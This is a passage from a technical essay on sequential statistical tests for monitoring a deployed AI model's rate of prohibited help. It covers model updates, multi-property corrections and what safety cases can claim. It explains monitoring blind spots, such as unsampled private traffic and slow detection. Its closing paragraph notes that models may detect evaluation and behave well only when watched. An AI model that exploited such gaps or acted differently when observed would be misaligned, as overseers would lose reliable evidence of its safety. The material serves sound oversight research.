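The test can continue through a model update, because the ceiling applies to whichever version handled each conversation. The false alarm guarantee still holds, but the old model's clean record is not evidence that the new version is safe. Xie notes that calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt when a system enters a new regime. Any claim about the judge's catch rate may likewise have to be suspended and re-established after an update.

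A gradual release can help the operator detect a problem early. If 5% of users get the new version first, the operator can log their conversations separately and run a separate test on them, with its own part of the 5% false alarm rate. A test on all conversations together could miss violations confined to the new version. For example, if the new version gives prohibited help in 10 of every 10,000 conversations and the old one in 0.5, the overall rate is 0.98 in 10,000, slightly below the ceiling, even though the new version's rate is ten times the ceiling.

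### Several properties at once

An operator will usually want to monitor several properties, such as help with weapons, help with fraud and the disclosure of private data. Reviewers can check each conversation for all of them. The simplest way to limit false alarms across all the tests is a Bonferroni correction. With five properties, each test raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 instead of 20, which keeps the chance of any false alarm within 5%. In the earlier example, this lengthens the time needed to detect a doubling from about 25 days to 28. The tests needn't be independent, and an alarm identifies the property that has passed its ceiling. An operator can also give a more serious property a larger share of the 5%.

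*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares this with two other ways to combine evidence from several streams. One averages the wealth across the tests, and the other multiplies it. Both raise an alarm when the result reaches 20.

Averaging is never slower than Bonferroni if the tests use the same bets, because when one of five tests reaches 100, the average is at least 20. Averaging also works under any dependence between the properties. However, the alarm shows only that at least one property has passed its ceiling, so the operator has to investigate which.

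Multiplying the wealths is much faster if an update weakens all of the model's safeguards. Five tests that have each reached a wealth of only 1.82 give a product of about 20. But if one property gets worse while the other four stay well below their ceilings, the shrinking wealths of those four can cancel the evidence from the fifth. Bharti and colleagues therefore propose a test that balances the two methods. It does about as well as Bonferroni when few streams have changed and better when many have.

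Their results don't transfer directly to this design because they assume one unchanging distribution per stream and test whether its mean is exactly zero. Multiplication is also invalid in general if reviewers score the same conversations for all five properties. One conversation could break several rules at once, and the expected product could then exceed 1 even if every property was within its ceiling. To multiply safely, the operator would need a separate random sample for each property, which would require five times as many labels. Averaging or Bonferroni keeps the guarantee when labels are shared.

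### What a safety argument can claim

Developers increasingly justify releasing a model with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The test could supply evidence for one claim in such an argument, that prohibited help stays within the ceiling.

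An alarm is strong evidence against that claim. If the share had been within the ceiling every day, the probability of ever getting an alarm would have been at most 5%. The safety case should then stop relying on the claim until the operator has found the cause and new data support the claim again. The alarm doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the model is unsafe. It also doesn't show how large the rise was or whether it is still going on, but the operator can find out both from the extra labels collected after the alarm.

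The absence of an alarm supports a much weaker claim. Suppose the test has run for 30 days, and reviewers have labeled 6,000 flagged and 6,000 unflagged conversations. They have found 54 violations among the flagged conversations, exactly the expected 0.9%, and none among the unflagged ones. The estimated share is 0.9 in 10,000, but 6,000 clean labels can't rule out a violation rate of 6 in 10,000 among unflagged conversations. At a confidence level of 95%, the operator can claim only that the average share was below about 7 in 10,000, which is seven times the ceiling.

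To claim that the share is *below* the ceiling, the operator has to run the reverse test described earlier, in which wealth grows while losses stay below the ceiling. If λ stays fixed and every day has the same number of draws, a wealth of 20 supports the claim that the average share since the start has been below 1 in 10,000. This is because the product of positive factors that average at most 1 can't exceed 1, so a mix of days above and below the ceiling can't produce growth unless the average share is below it.

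The reverse test needs far more labels than raising an alarm does. The weight of 1.98 limits λ to about 0.5. If the true share is half the ceiling and the judge catches 90% of violations, it needs about 157,000 labels, or more than a year of reviewing. Even if reviewers never found a violation, it would need about 59,000.

With Xu and colleagues' method, an operator starts with the strictest setting of a safety classifier, which blocks everything, and loosens it only as far as the evidence supports. With high probability, the risk never exceeds the limit at any setting the method chooses. The method assumes that stricter settings never raise the risk and that the distribution of conversations doesn't change. The second assumption is unlikely to hold when users adapt.

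A safety case that cites the absence of an alarm should therefore also state what the test would have detected. For this design, a tenfold rise in violations would typically have led to an alarm within a day if the judge still caught 90% of them, but a doubling that the judge mostly missed could have gone undetected for more than a year. These typical times come from an approximation, so a real safety case would need simulations.

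The claim also covers only the conversations that reviewers are allowed to read. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that privacy commitments to business customers can prevent companies from sharing their logs. If such commitments also keep 20% of traffic out of the sample, the test provides no evidence about that 20%, and the violation rate there could be much higher.

Even so, the test has an advantage over assessments before release. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in deployment. This test samples real conversations after they have ended, so a model can't tell which 400 conversations the reviewers will read, though it could still behave well whenever it suspects that someone might be watching.
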